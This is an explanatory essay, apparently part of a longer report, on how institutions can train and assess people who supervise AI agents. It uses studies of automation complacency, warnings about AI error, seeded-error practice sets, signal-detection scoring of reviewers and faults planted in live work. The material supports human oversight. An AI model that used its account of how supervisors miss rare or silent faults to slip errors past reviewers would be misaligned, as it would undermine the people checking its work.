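Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised a way to teach judgments of this kind. His method, now called ShadowBox, gives trainees a realistic story that stops at several decision points. At each one, they rank a few options, such as possible actions, goals or pieces of information to seek, and write down why. They then see how a panel of experts, who did the exercise once in advance, ranked the same options and why, including any minority view. Finally, the trainees write down what the experts noticed that they had missed.

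Hintze tested the method with 29 recently promoted fire officers, who worked through four scenarios in a day. On the last scenario, the officers who had been shown the experts' answers scored 86.9 for agreement with the experts, and the others scored 73.6. Hintze led the discussions himself, so the result doesn't show whether the method works without a teacher.

*The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) reports a trial that left out the discussion. Gary Klein also studied fire commanders. The trainees were Marines learning to deal with civilians abroad without making enemies of them. In one scenario, Marines had accidentally fired into a peaceful crowd and injured three children. Twenty-nine trainees saw the experts' answers, and 31 did the same exercises without them.

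In the first scenario, the 29 Marines who saw the experts' answers matched the experts' first choice 46% of the time. By the fourth, about three hours later, they matched it 59% of the time, while the comparison group did so 44% of the time. However, eight of the 29 moved away from the experts' choices. All 29 were also at one base, while the comparison group came from two.

In a second study, 30 Army officers used tablets and took an average of 47 minutes. Their agreement with the experts rose from 48% to 58%, but the study had no comparison group.

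These are useful gains for one or three hours of training, but Klein and Borders measured only agreement with experts, not whether anyone handled civilians better. Both work for companies that develop the method. They also think, without data, that a skilled teacher running decision games with a small group would do better than ShadowBox. They recommend ShadowBox mainly because such teachers are scarce.

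Klein and Borders dropped five of the eight experts on their panel because the five didn't share the approach the training was meant to teach, which was to win civilians' trust. This was reasonable, since the five had long combat experience but had seldom worked cooperatively with civilians. Still, the Marines learned as a result to agree with three people chosen partly for their views. An institution training supervisors of agents would face the same choice. If its panel included people who accept any report that passes its tests, newcomers would learn to do that too.

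The report that dropped 578 deliveries would make a good ShadowBox exercise. Tom could read the story up to the point where the list shrinks, then rank four options: accept the late rate, recalculate it, ask for a list of the dropped records, or count the suppliers. Ines might rank asking for the dropped records first, because a delivery with no arrival time may never have arrived. Another reviewer might count the suppliers first because it takes seconds. Tom could learn from both answers without either reviewer present.

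All these projects drew on experts' judgment before building the training. A meta-analysis, which combines results from separate studies, gives this approach wider support. It compared training based on cognitive task analysis, the structured interviewing described earlier, with training whose designers chose the content in other ways. Training based on task analysis had an average advantage of 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical trainee on such a course would do better than about 81% of those on the other courses.

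That is a large effect, and it fits the finding that expert surgeons who taught without such help left out nearly three-quarters of the decisions. But the meta-analysis included relatively few studies, and the benefit varied widely with the type of analysis and the setting. The meta-analysis also compared courses with other courses, so it can't show that a course will replace an expert.

### What the trainees already had

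Airlines come closest to replacing real practice completely. An experienced pilot moving to a new type of airliner can do all the training in a simulator, and their first flight in the real aircraft may have passengers on board. But the pilot already knows how to fly a large jet, so the simulator teaches the differences between one airliner and another, and a training captain sits in the other seat for the first flights. The beginners in Illinois still needed about 38 hours in the air after 11 hours in the trainer.

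This distinction also matters for supervising agents. Someone who has analysed supplier data for ten years and now supervises an agent doing it is a little like the airline pilot. They have to learn how agents work and fail, and a short course might cover much of that. A graduate who has never analysed supplier data is closer to the Illinois beginners and needs to learn the subject too.

The Navy recruits had no such experience, but they had human instructors. After four weeks with an early version of the Digital Tutor, students outscored those instructors on a knowledge test. Fletcher and Morrison still call the instructors essential. The instructors kept order, helped when the software couldn't deal with a student's answer, and ran study sessions with physical equipment. They also told the recruits "sea stories" and introduced them to the Navy's customs, though Fletcher and Morrison admit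 that the value of this is hard to measure.

A supervisor of agents also has to know things such as which mistakes colleagues will forgive and whom to warn before holding back a report. This is roughly what Harry Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, which people pick up by living among those who have it. A troubleshooting test wouldn't show whether someone lacked it, and none of the trials tested whether people could learn it without spending time in the job.

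### How far does agent supervision fit?

The successful projects all used experts' judgment and gave trainees realistic cases with quick feedback. The tasks also changed little between the design of the training and its use. Agent supervision has only some of these advantages.

The greatest advantage of formal training for supervisors is that its cases can be realistic. Trainees can read copied traces, which are exactly what a supervisor reads at work, whereas a manikin only imitates a patient. A course can also make up for the rarity of faults. In the earlier invented example, someone who supervised a very reliable agent learned of only five faults a year. A course with 50 faulty runs and 100 sound ones, at ten minutes each, would take 25 hours and contain as many faults as ten years of that job. Trainees wouldn't necessarily learn ten years' worth from them, but Sherlock's results suggest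 that compressing experience in this way can work. Trainees would also need to remember that faults are much rarer in real work than in the course.

Recorded runs are less useful for learning to plan a task or to step in while the agent is working. ShadowBox has a similar weakness, because a trainee's choice doesn't change what happens next in the story. Trainees could instead direct a live agent on a copy of the data, much as the Navy recruits worked on real software. But the agent may do the task differently each time, so nobody can prepare the right answers in advance, and an expert may still have to watch.

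Feedback can be much better in a course than at work. If a team already knows about a fault in a run, a trainee can find out within seconds whether they caught it. The team can be less sure that a run is sound, because it knows only that nobody has found a fault. A trainee who finds a fault the experts missed would be told they were wrong, and might learn to ignore a useful suspicion. If several trainees object to the same step in a supposedly sound run, the team should check it again.

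Expert judgment is scarcer, because few people yet know both a subject and the AI agents used in it well. A course could start with the faults that subject experts recognise and add lessons about agents as people learn them. The Digital Tutor's weak result in security suggests that lectures are a poor way to fill the gaps.

Agent supervision compares worst with these trades on stability. The F-15 test station and the human body change slowly, if at all, so a good course can stay useful for years. Only the first week of the 16-week Digital Tutor course was ready in April 2009, and the designers had finished seven weeks by November 2010. If a new model arrived every three months, an agent would change about six times in those 19 months. The Navy could also spread the cost over about 2,000 new technicians a year, whereas Ines's team has only Tom to train.

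A team like hers would do better with a cheap collection of its own recent runs than with elaborate software. When the model changes, she could rerun the same tasks on the new one and see which faults still appear. Larger institutions, or several employers in the same field, could share the cost of a fuller course on the parts of the subject that change slowly.

Recorded cases could probably replace much of the reviewing that Tom and Ines do separately in the early weeks, and they could give Tom far more faults to look for than five runs a week would. The later weeks, when he releases reports to real buyers, would be harder to replace. He can learn from a recorded case that a late rate is wrong, but he learns how a wrong rate affects a buyer, and whom he should have called first, by dealing with the buyer who relied on it.

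## Does training help people catch AI errors?

Supervisors of AI agents have to doubt a machine that is usually right. Training might help by making them more suspicious of AI in general, teaching them which faults to expect, or making them better at checking the work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it. Someone can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and still miss the error. Nearly all the studies reviewed in the paper measured whether people relied on the AI, but few directly measured whether they doubted or checked its answers.

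### Letting people see the machine fail

Psychologists studied this problem long before today's AI. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had engineering students look after a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, identified the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check it by calling up tank levels and gas flows. The researchers told all of them that the aid could fail. Half also saw it fail in training, when it raised no alarm for two of ten faults.

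In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well. Experiencing one failure during the test seems to have taught the students who had only heard about failures what the others had learned in training, but at work that first failure could do serious damage.

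For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis. About three-quarters of the students ordered the wrong repair, and the training made no difference. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory had instead trained students with false diagnoses. They checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that trainees see every function of a system fail.

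An AI agent can report a wrong late-delivery rate or fail to mention that it dropped 578 deliveries. Practice at catching wrong figures may not teach Tom to look for what the agent left out.

Looking in the right place isn't always enough either. A fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had called up all the readings they needed to prove the diagnosis wrong. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) also describes people who look at the evidence without realizing what it means.

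The experiment had only 23 usable participants. In a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from relying too much on automated aids, and that experts do it too. The two results are compatible because training can make an error rarer without preventing it. In the experiment, 18% of the students who had seen missed alarms in training still missed the next one.

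### Warnings

Telling people that AI makes mistakes takes almost no time or money. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested the effect of such a warning in three experiments. Participants saw pictures of fictitious tissue samples and decided whether each patient was ill, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI system suggested an answer for each sample. Its answer was right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for all ten that had one particular mix of colours. The table shows how often people misjudged those ten.

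| Participants | Warning | Warned | Not warned | Worked without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 students | 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% | – |
| 198 people online | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 30% | – |
| 243 people online | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 35% | 4% |

Some of the students instead heard the same fact put differently, that 80% of the recommendations were correct. They misjudged 20% of the samples, which was not reliably different from the rate in either of the other student groups.

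The last row is the most worrying. People working alone hardly ever made this mistake, but people with AI advice made it about a third of the time, and the warning made no significant difference. Afterwards, 85% of the warned participants said they had noticed errors, and they estimated the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They knew that some of the advice was bad but still followed it on samples they could have judged by eye.

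After the researchers switched the AI off, the warned group repeated the AI's mistake on 15% of the samples and the unwarned group on 24%. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI, which Vicente and Matute take as a sign that warnings protect people from absorbing an AI's bias. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence for a lasting benefit is weak.

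A general warning also did poorly in a study that Blanchard and colleagues describe, where a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. Specific information looks more promising. In another study they cite, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. Telling a supervisor that an agent loses records when it combines files would probably help more than saying that it can make mistakes.

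### Knowing what to look for

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 32 US government analysts. Each judged whether 40 pictures were photographs or AI-made, took a 30-minute online lesson on particular faults in AI-made images, and then judged 40 more. Half the analysts saw the two sets in the opposite order, so a difference in difficulty between the sets couldn't explain the result.

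The lesson covered five kinds of giveaway: impossible anatomy, waxy or too-perfect textures, objects that couldn't work, wrong shadows or reflections, and scenes that make no historical or cultural sense. It raised accuracy by 9 percentage points from 72%, though the true gain could plausibly be between 3 and 15 points.

Most of the gain came from real photographs. The analysts had been too quick to call these fake, and the lesson improved their accuracy on them by 14 points. On AI-made pictures, the gain was only 4 points and could be due to chance. A course with the same effect on supervisors would save time because they would send back fewer good reports, but they wouldn't stop more of the bad ones.

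Earlier courses often had the opposite effect. One that Kamali and colleagues cite made people nearly 20 points better at spotting AI-made faces but 5 points worse at recognising real ones. The analysts' lesson may have avoided this because it included photographs with harmless flaws, such as compression marks, to show that a flaw doesn't prove a picture is fake. Examples also seem to matter, since a written checklist of visual clues, with no pictures or feedback, produced no significant improvement in another study.

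After the lesson, the analysts' accuracy on portraits rose by about 40 points but did not change significantly on any other type of picture. Kamali and colleagues suspect that the analysts had been relying on hands and bodies, which portraits barely show, and that the lesson taught them to look at skin and texture instead. Training may therefore help most with tasks where people don't yet know what to look for, and institutions could identify those tasks by testing newcomers before training them.

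The analysts took their second test straight after the lesson, so it doesn't show how long the skill lasts. People can also improve a lot and still be far from reliable. In a study of AI-made faces reported by ScienceAlert, people with ordinary face-recognition ability spotted 31% of the fakes without training and 51% with it.

Knowing how to use an AI tool is different from knowing how it fails. In a 2023 experiment reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 373 management consultants a business problem chosen because it was beyond GPT-4, then the strongest model available. The consultants had to recommend a decision using financial data and interview comments. Some had no AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus an overview of prompt engineering (how to word requests to an AI).

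| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the answer (score) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The 11-point gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the overview helped. The consultants who had the overview worked fastest and wrote the most coherent answers, but they were wrong most often. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI.

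On another set of tasks, which GPT-4 could do well, consultants with the overview produced slightly better work than those with GPT-4 alone. Prompt training may help people get better work from an AI without helping them notice when they should ignore it. Today's models are far stronger and might well solve that business problem, but people would have the same difficulty with any task that a newer model gets wrong convincingly.

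### Help with the checking itself

Someone who suspects an answer is wrong still has to check it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two simple aids to checking. They asked people hard questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and told them that the AI's answers were usually, but not always, right. The AI was right 75% of the time, so anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%.

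In one study, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 before choosing between two answers. Half of them first read an AI-written argument for each answer. This group got 73% right and the others got 69%, which isn't clear evidence that the arguments helped overall. Reading both arguments did seem to help when the AI was wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

In the other study, 106 freelancers each received GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also had an AI-written list of points to look up. Where GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that at least one point on the list would probably send a non-expert in the right direction. The freelancers with the list got 73% right, and those without it got 74%.

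After about 16 hours of research each, the freelancers did about as well as if they had accepted every answer unread. They may have corrected some wrong answers and rejected some right ones. They also became more confident in the AI's answers as they researched, including the wrong ones. A checklist seems to help little if people can't judge what they find.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed an AI system when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong. Getting a second opinion helped, and so did cognitive forcing, or making people think before they can accept the AI's answer. Neither showing how uncertain the AI was nor explaining its answer with examples had a clear effect. A poor first impression of the AI made people's reliance worse, which is another reason to show newcomers the AI's good work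 alongside its failures.

In 20 of the studies, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. A supervisor normally sees the agent's finished work first, and may think less independently than those participants did. Most participants were also novices. Still, the results support having Tom write down the late rate he expects before he opens a report, which is a simple form of cognitive forcing.

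### What the trials measured

The trials tried to change different things, so a good result in one says little about the others.

| Trial | What it tried to change | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | Suspicion, through experience of one kind of failure | How much people checked, and which failures they caught |
| Vicente and Matute | General suspicion, through a warning | How often people followed wrong advice, and whether they had noticed errors |
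| Kamali and colleagues | Knowledge of particular faults | Correct verdicts on real and AI-made pictures |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Skill at prompting | Correct recommendations, time and quality |
| Recchia and colleagues | Ability to check | Correct answers, and confidence in them |

None of these trials involved a long agent task. The spacecraft simulation comes closest to watching an agent work, because the students monitored a running system for 100 minutes while doing other jobs, but its aid could only raise alarms and suggest repairs. In the other trials, people judged a picture, an answer or a piece of advice they were given. A supervisor with a 7,000-word trace must first find the step that needs judging, and no trial here tested whether training helps people do that.

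### What people learn now

Training courses have spread faster than evidence that they work. Anthropic offers a well-known free online course on the AI fluency framework, which the academics Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller developed. The framework divides working with AI into four abilities. Delegation is deciding what to give to the AI and what to keep. Description is telling the AI what you want and how to do it. Discernment is judging what the AI produces, and diligence is taking responsibility for how you use it.

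Discernment is the part of the framework closest to catching errors. It covers the AI's reasoning as well as its finished product, so a learner who applied it to the fruit-fly analysis would have asked how the agent got its averages. But the framework is written for every subject, so a learner wouldn't find out from it that flies differ from one another. There seems to be no published trial of whether people who take the course catch more errors.

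Employers' courses tend to be more practical. Salesforce's free Agentblazer courses teach people to build and manage agents on the company's own software. The accounting firm PwC told Business Insider in 2025 that it expected new auditors to be overseeing AI within about three years, and that it was teaching them critical thinking and professional scepticism earlier. An auditor's scepticism is a habit of asking for evidence, which should be more useful than a general distrust of AI. Neither company appears to have published a test of whether its trainees find more faults.

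### Drivers who don't drive

Developers of self-driving cars have been training people to supervise AI for longer than most employers have. During tests, a safety driver sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. California's testing rules have required developers to teach these drivers what the system can and can't do, give them time behind the wheel beside an experienced driver, and have them practice recovering from hazardous situations.

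In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and gave no audible warning until 0.2 seconds before. This late alarm was much like the silent failures in the spacecraft experiment. The safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone.

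More teaching about the car's limits might not have helped. The driver's job existed because the car could fail, and Uber's rules banned phones. The investigators blamed her inattention for the crash, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that sets in when a machine nearly always works. A few months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people per car to one. It had cameras facing the drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Afterwards, it went back to two people and began monitoring them in real time.

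The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Someone who supervises an AI agent can also be held responsible for an arrangement their employer designed. Supervisors' attention fades too, as it did in Anthropic's approval test. A course before the job starts can't do much about that, but shorter shifts, a second reviewer or occasional planted faults might help.

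If an AI agent requests approval only when it is unsure, training its supervisor to answer questions well won't help with the mistakes it never flags. Waymo's remote assistance for driverless cars has the same weakness. The car sends questions to an assistant, such as whether a lane is closed, and keeps control of the driving. One assistant can help many cars this way, but the car has to detect that it needs help.

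### A practice set for Tom

Ines could give Tom the kind of practice these trials suggest with a small collection of recorded runs that includes seeded errors, which are faults she plants on purpose. A set of 40 runs, for example, would take just under seven hours at ten minutes each.

| Kind of run | Number | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Real runs with a fault somebody found | 10 | Show what faults look like at work |
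| Runs with a seeded error | 10 | Cover serious faults that the team has rarely or never seen |
| The same ten runs without the error | 10 | Show whether Tom can tell good work from bad |
| Sound runs with something odd in them | 10 | Teach him that an oddity isn't always a fault |

The seeded errors should include both false statements and silent omissions, because practice with one kind may not carry over to the other. To plant a realistic omission, Ines should go back to the step where the agent combines its files, change the instruction so that the agent loses some records, and let it continue from there. The rest of the trace will then fit the mistake, as it would in a real run. If she changes only the late rate in the final report, Tom can find the error by comparing two numbers.

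Tom should see the two versions of a run on different days, and Ines should count a pair as correct only if he accepts the sound version and rejects the faulty one. Under this rule, rejecting every run gets no pairs right, and guessing gets about a quarter right. After each verdict, Tom should see the step where the fault began and the earliest sign of it. Half of these runs contain a fault, far more than he will see at work, so his last sessions should use a batch with very few faulty runs.

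Seeded errors are limited to the faults Ines can imagine, and Tom may learn to recognise her style. She could ask a colleague from another team or a second agent to plant some, and replace seeded errors with real ones as the team finds them. She must keep the whole set away from live reports, or a planted fault could reach a buyer.

The set also goes out of date when the model changes. Ines can rerun the tasks on the new model, but a single run without a mistake is weak evidence that the mistake is gone. If the new model still makes it in one run out of ten, one rerun has a 90% chance of missing it, and ten reruns have a 35% chance of all missing it. Getting that chance below 5% takes 29 reruns. That may be practical for a report that costs little to generate, since a program can compare most of the results with the known right answer.

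Faults that come from the data, such as deliveries with no arrival time, can stay in the set. Ines can retire faults specific to the old model once enough reruns have failed to reproduce them, and she should replace them with mistakes from the new model's first few weeks. She should also hold back a few runs that Tom has never seen, because after a second pass through the set he may remember the answers.

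## How can an institution tell who has the skill?

Ines has to decide when Tom can release reports without her. A course certificate would be easy to check, but it only shows that he finished the course. In the consulting experiment, people given an overview of prompting were wrong most often. Tom's confidence is a poor guide too, since the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers grew more confident even in the wrong ones. She also can't judge him by how often he interrupts the agent, because Anthropic's figures don't show whether frequent interrupters were right to interrupt.

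An employer could ask people to rate their own ability. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies in which people both rated their knowledge of AI and took a test of it. The correlation was 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match, and the true figure could plausibly be zero. The estimate is uncertain because all three studies came from one research programme and the largest has an unexplained inconsistency in its statistics. Still, it gives an employer no reason to accept a self-rating in place of a test.

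Asking people about their habits may be more useful than asking about their ability. Verí describes a questionnaire by Lau and colleagues about how people verify what an AI tells them. People who scored higher were better at judging whether claims were true in a fact-checking task with a GPT model.

An employer can't simply buy a better test. Verí reviewed 24 publications and found no validated test for individuals that covers the full set of skills for controlling agents. Those skills include giving an agent no more access than it needs, noticing when new evidence has made an approved plan wrong, and distinguishing an agent's claim that it has finished from proof that it has. Some tests cover part of the set, and the search wasn't exhaustive. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) cite this gap in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. They work for the Straits Institute for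 Applied AI, which is designing a commercial test of how well people work with AI.

### Is working with AI a separate ability?

An employer could test people without AI if those who are best at a job were also best at doing it with AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered some questions alone and others while chatting with an AI model, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. People got 55.5% right alone. GPT-4o raised this by about 24 percentage points and Llama by about 16.

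The correlation between people's ability when working alone and their ability when working with AI was 0.34, so people who did better alone tended to do better with AI, but not always. The correlation may be low partly because ability was measured imprecisely, since many people answered only three questions alone. Among those who answered six, it was 0.64. Even then, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI was unrelated to ability when working alone. They don't claim they can rank individuals.

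In one study, people whose messages took more account of what the AI knew tended to do better when working with it, but not significantly better when working alone. Other AI models scored how much the messages took this into account. A clear message might also get a better answer for other reasons, so the study doesn't show that training people to think about what an AI knows would help.

These people could question the AI as they worked, whereas someone reviewing a finished report often can't. Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed an older experiment in which 1,621 people answered questions either alone or with an AI's recommendation and explanation, which they couldn't reply to. The recommendations helped only on questions the AI got right. On every question it got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people working alone. The people who saw its advice also differed greatly in how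 readily they deferred to it.

This makes a simple accuracy score hard to interpret. If 3% of an agent's reports are faulty, someone who accepts every report will get 97% of verdicts right, and will score even higher when the agent improves. Ines needs to measure Tom's ability to recognise a fault separately from his general willingness to accept reports.

### Two reviewers and a hundred reports

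An institution can use signal detection theory to tell which reviewers have the skill, by counting two kinds of mistake. A miss is a faulty report that the reviewer accepts, and a false alarm is a sound report that the reviewer flags. In an invented example, two reviewers each judge the same 100 reports, ten of which are faulty, and each false alarm costs £20 in wasted checking.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
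|---|---|---|
| Faulty reports flagged, out of 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Sound reports flagged, out of 90 | 27 | 2 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 100 | 71 | 94 |
| Sensitivity | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Cost of mistakes if a miss costs £100 | £740 | £440 |
| Cost of mistakes if a miss costs £1,000 | £2,540 | £4,040 |

Accepting every report unread would give 90 correct verdicts, more than A's 71. If Ines counted only the faults caught, she would prefer A, but someone who flagged every report would beat them both.

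Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well a reviewer can tell faulty reports from sound ones. The theory assumes that each report arouses some suspicion and the reviewer flags it if the suspicion passes a threshold. Faulty reports arouse more suspicion on average, but some sound reports arouse more than some faulty ones. If suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of report, *d′* is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations.

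A flags 30% of the sound reports, which puts A's threshold 0.52 standard deviations above the average for sound reports. A also flags 80% of the faulty ones, so the threshold is 0.84 standard deviations below the average for faulty reports. The two averages are 0.52 + 0.84, or about 1.4, standard deviations apart. B flags about 2% of the sound reports and 60% of the faulty ones, so for B the distance is 2.01 + 0.25, or about 2.3. B is better at telling faulty reports from sound ones, but misses more faults because B's threshold is much higher.

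Which reviewer is better depends on how much a missed fault costs. B misses two more faults than A but raises 25 fewer false alarms, which saves £500. B is therefore cheaper overall only if each missed fault costs less than £250.

Ines could also ask B to flag more. If the bell curves are accurate, B could catch eight faults, as many as A, with only about seven false alarms. At £1,000 a miss, B's mistakes would then cost about £2,140, less than A's. A would need to get better at recognising faults, whereas B mainly needs to know how much a miss matters.

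Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold. If correct verdicts cost nothing, it reduces to flagging a report when the chance of a fault is greater than the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. If a false alarm costs £20 and a miss costs £1,000, the threshold is 20 ÷ 1,020, so B should flag any report with more than about a 2% chance of being wrong. If a miss costs £100, the threshold is about 17%.

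Ten faulty reports are too few to be sure of any of this. A reviewer who catches six of ten might catch anywhere from 26% to 88% in the long run, and one who catches eight might catch 44% to 97%. Ines would need to test both reviewers on many more faults before using their scores to choose between them.

### When the AI can pass the test

Tom could also paste each report into another AI and copy its verdict. Ines could forbid this, but Tom will have AI at work, and Riedl and Weidmann's results suggest that a test without AI would measure a somewhat different ability. Peh and colleagues therefore let candidates use AI, after measuring how well the AI does on its own.

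A question's AI floor, *c*, is the chance that someone without the skill passes by the best low-effort method, such as handing in the AI's own answer. The question's information is how much the result helps an examiner estimate a person's ability. If that person's chance of passing is *P*, the floor multiplies the information by 1 − *c*/*P*.

If *c* is 0.6 and *P* is 0.8, the multiplier is 1 − 0.6/0.8, or 0.25, so three-quarters of the information is lost. For example, if 50 of 100 candidates have the skill, all 50 pass, and so do 30 of the others, who copied the AI. Information is lost because the examiner can't tell which 30 of the 80 passes came from copying. A test of such questions would need four times as many to be as precise as a test with no floor.

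Peh and colleagues estimate the floor by running the AI on a question many times before any candidate sees it. In about 700 runs, many ways of making a task harder for people made no difference to the AI. It detected the conflict between two figures in all ten runs of one task. When given both a draft with errors and the source, it corrected every error. An exam question that asked Tom to compare a report's totals with its table might therefore measure only whether he had pasted both into an AI.

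They suggest adding information partway through a task, or switching the AI off afterwards and asking candidates about the work they have just handed in. In earlier research they cite, about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed every test. Ines could ask Tom why he accepted a report and which step he would check if the late rate looked too low.

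Peh and colleagues graded 155 answers copied straight from the AI, and only one reached the passing standard. Ten of the 16 questions in their bank seemed safe because the AI's own work failed. But a candidate can do more than copy once, and only three of those ten stayed safe in every condition against the most effective low-effort methods the researchers could devise. The evidence comes from one AI model and simulated candidates, and an AI assistant did most of the marking, so it doesn't show how well the test would identify skilled people.

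If an AI reliably catches a certain kind of fault by itself, an employer doesn't need to test Tom on that kind, only on the faults the AI misses.

### Planting faults in live work

The practice runs described earlier could also serve as an exam, but Tom would know that he was being tested. In a 1988 study of supermarket cashiers, Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli found that cashiers' speed when they knew they were being timed was only weakly related to their usual speed. Similarly, a reviewer who finds every fault during an exam may skim in everyday work.

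Airports deal with this by testing security staff as they work. Software adds artificial images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener whether they caught the fake. Ines could similarly slip a report with a seeded error into Tom's queue, as long as the software removes it after his verdict so it can't reach a buyer. She should tell him about the tests beforehand, or he may take them as a trap.

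Suppose Tom reviews 20 reports a day, and one report a week contains a planted fault. After a year he will have seen about 50 planted faults. If he catches 40 of them, the true share of such faults that he catches is probably between 66% and 90%. That is a much more informative result than a ten-fault exam would give, and it takes only about eight hours of his reviewing time. Ines would also need to check some of the reports he sends back, because the planted faults measure his misses but not his false alarms.

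Testing people at work also shows how well they catch faults when faults are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that this was mainly because people needed stronger evidence before they reported a target, while their ability to tell when one was present changed little. Several attempts to make people readier to report targets failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback worked.

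Reading a trace is not much like searching a picture, but the same thing could easily happen to Tom. His practice set, in which half the runs are faulty, would then make him look better than he is at work. Planting one fault a week gives a more realistic result, though it still makes faults more common than usual.

### Staged exams

Some situations are too rare or too dangerous to plant in live work. Ines can't have an agent start sending confidential prices to a supplier to see whether Tom stops it. Medical schools have the same problem, and many use the objective structured clinical examination, in which candidates move through a series of stations, each with a set task. An examiner may mark them against a checklist. At some stations, a trained actor plays a patient with the same history for every candidate.

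A supervisor's exam could test whether candidates can write a task, read a trace, stop a live agent and warn a buyer about a doubtful figure. It would need many stations because, as Peh and colleagues point out, performance on one practical task only weakly predicts performance on another. Someone who does well with a single trace may have been lucky in which one they got.

A high average score can also hide a serious mistake. At one medical school, many students with high overall marks missed actions essential to patient safety. Some licensing exams therefore fail candidates for certain errors, however well they do on the rest. An exam for supervisors could likewise fail anyone who lets the agent send out the confidential prices.

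Giving every candidate the same agent is harder than giving them the same patient. Peh and colleagues use one fixed version of a model but don't script what it does, so two candidates may see it make different mistakes. An examiner could instead show every candidate the same recorded run and stop it at the point where the candidate must decide what to do. This would be fairer, but it wouldn't test what a candidate does after stepping in.

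### Licences, and how long skill lasts

Pilots and nuclear reactor operators have to keep proving their skill. Under the standard US rules, an airline captain takes a proficiency check every 12 months, and another check or a simulator session about halfway between. Airline pilots must also have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A US reactor operator's licence lasts six years, but the operator has to pass a practical test every year and a written exam at least every two years. To keep the licence active, they must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter.

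Both systems require recent practice as well as tests, and both limit what a licence covers. A pilot needs a separate qualification for each type of airliner, and a reactor operator's licence covers only a particular plant. An employer could likewise approve Tom to review delivery reports without approving him to supervise an agent that negotiates contracts. It is hard to say how much the retesting itself improves safety, because airlines and nuclear plants take many other precautions.

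Research on skill decay gives a rough idea of how long people can go without practice. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Winfred Arthur and colleagues, 1998) combined results from 53 articles. After more than a year without practice, performance had dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations, which means a typical person would do worse than about 92% of the group had done at the start. Accuracy and mental skills declined more than speed and physical skills. This is a concern for supervisors, whose work is mostly mental and depends on accuracy.

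Most supervisors won't stop work for a year, but they may stop using part of their skill. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft fairly well by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display. Someone who reviews agents' work every day might similarly forget how to calculate a late rate from the raw data, because the agent always does it.

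None of this shows when to retest people who supervise agents. It makes more sense to retest when the model changes than once a year, because new models arrive much more often than that. If the agent stayed the same, a yearly test, with an extra one after a long absence, would be a reasonable guess.

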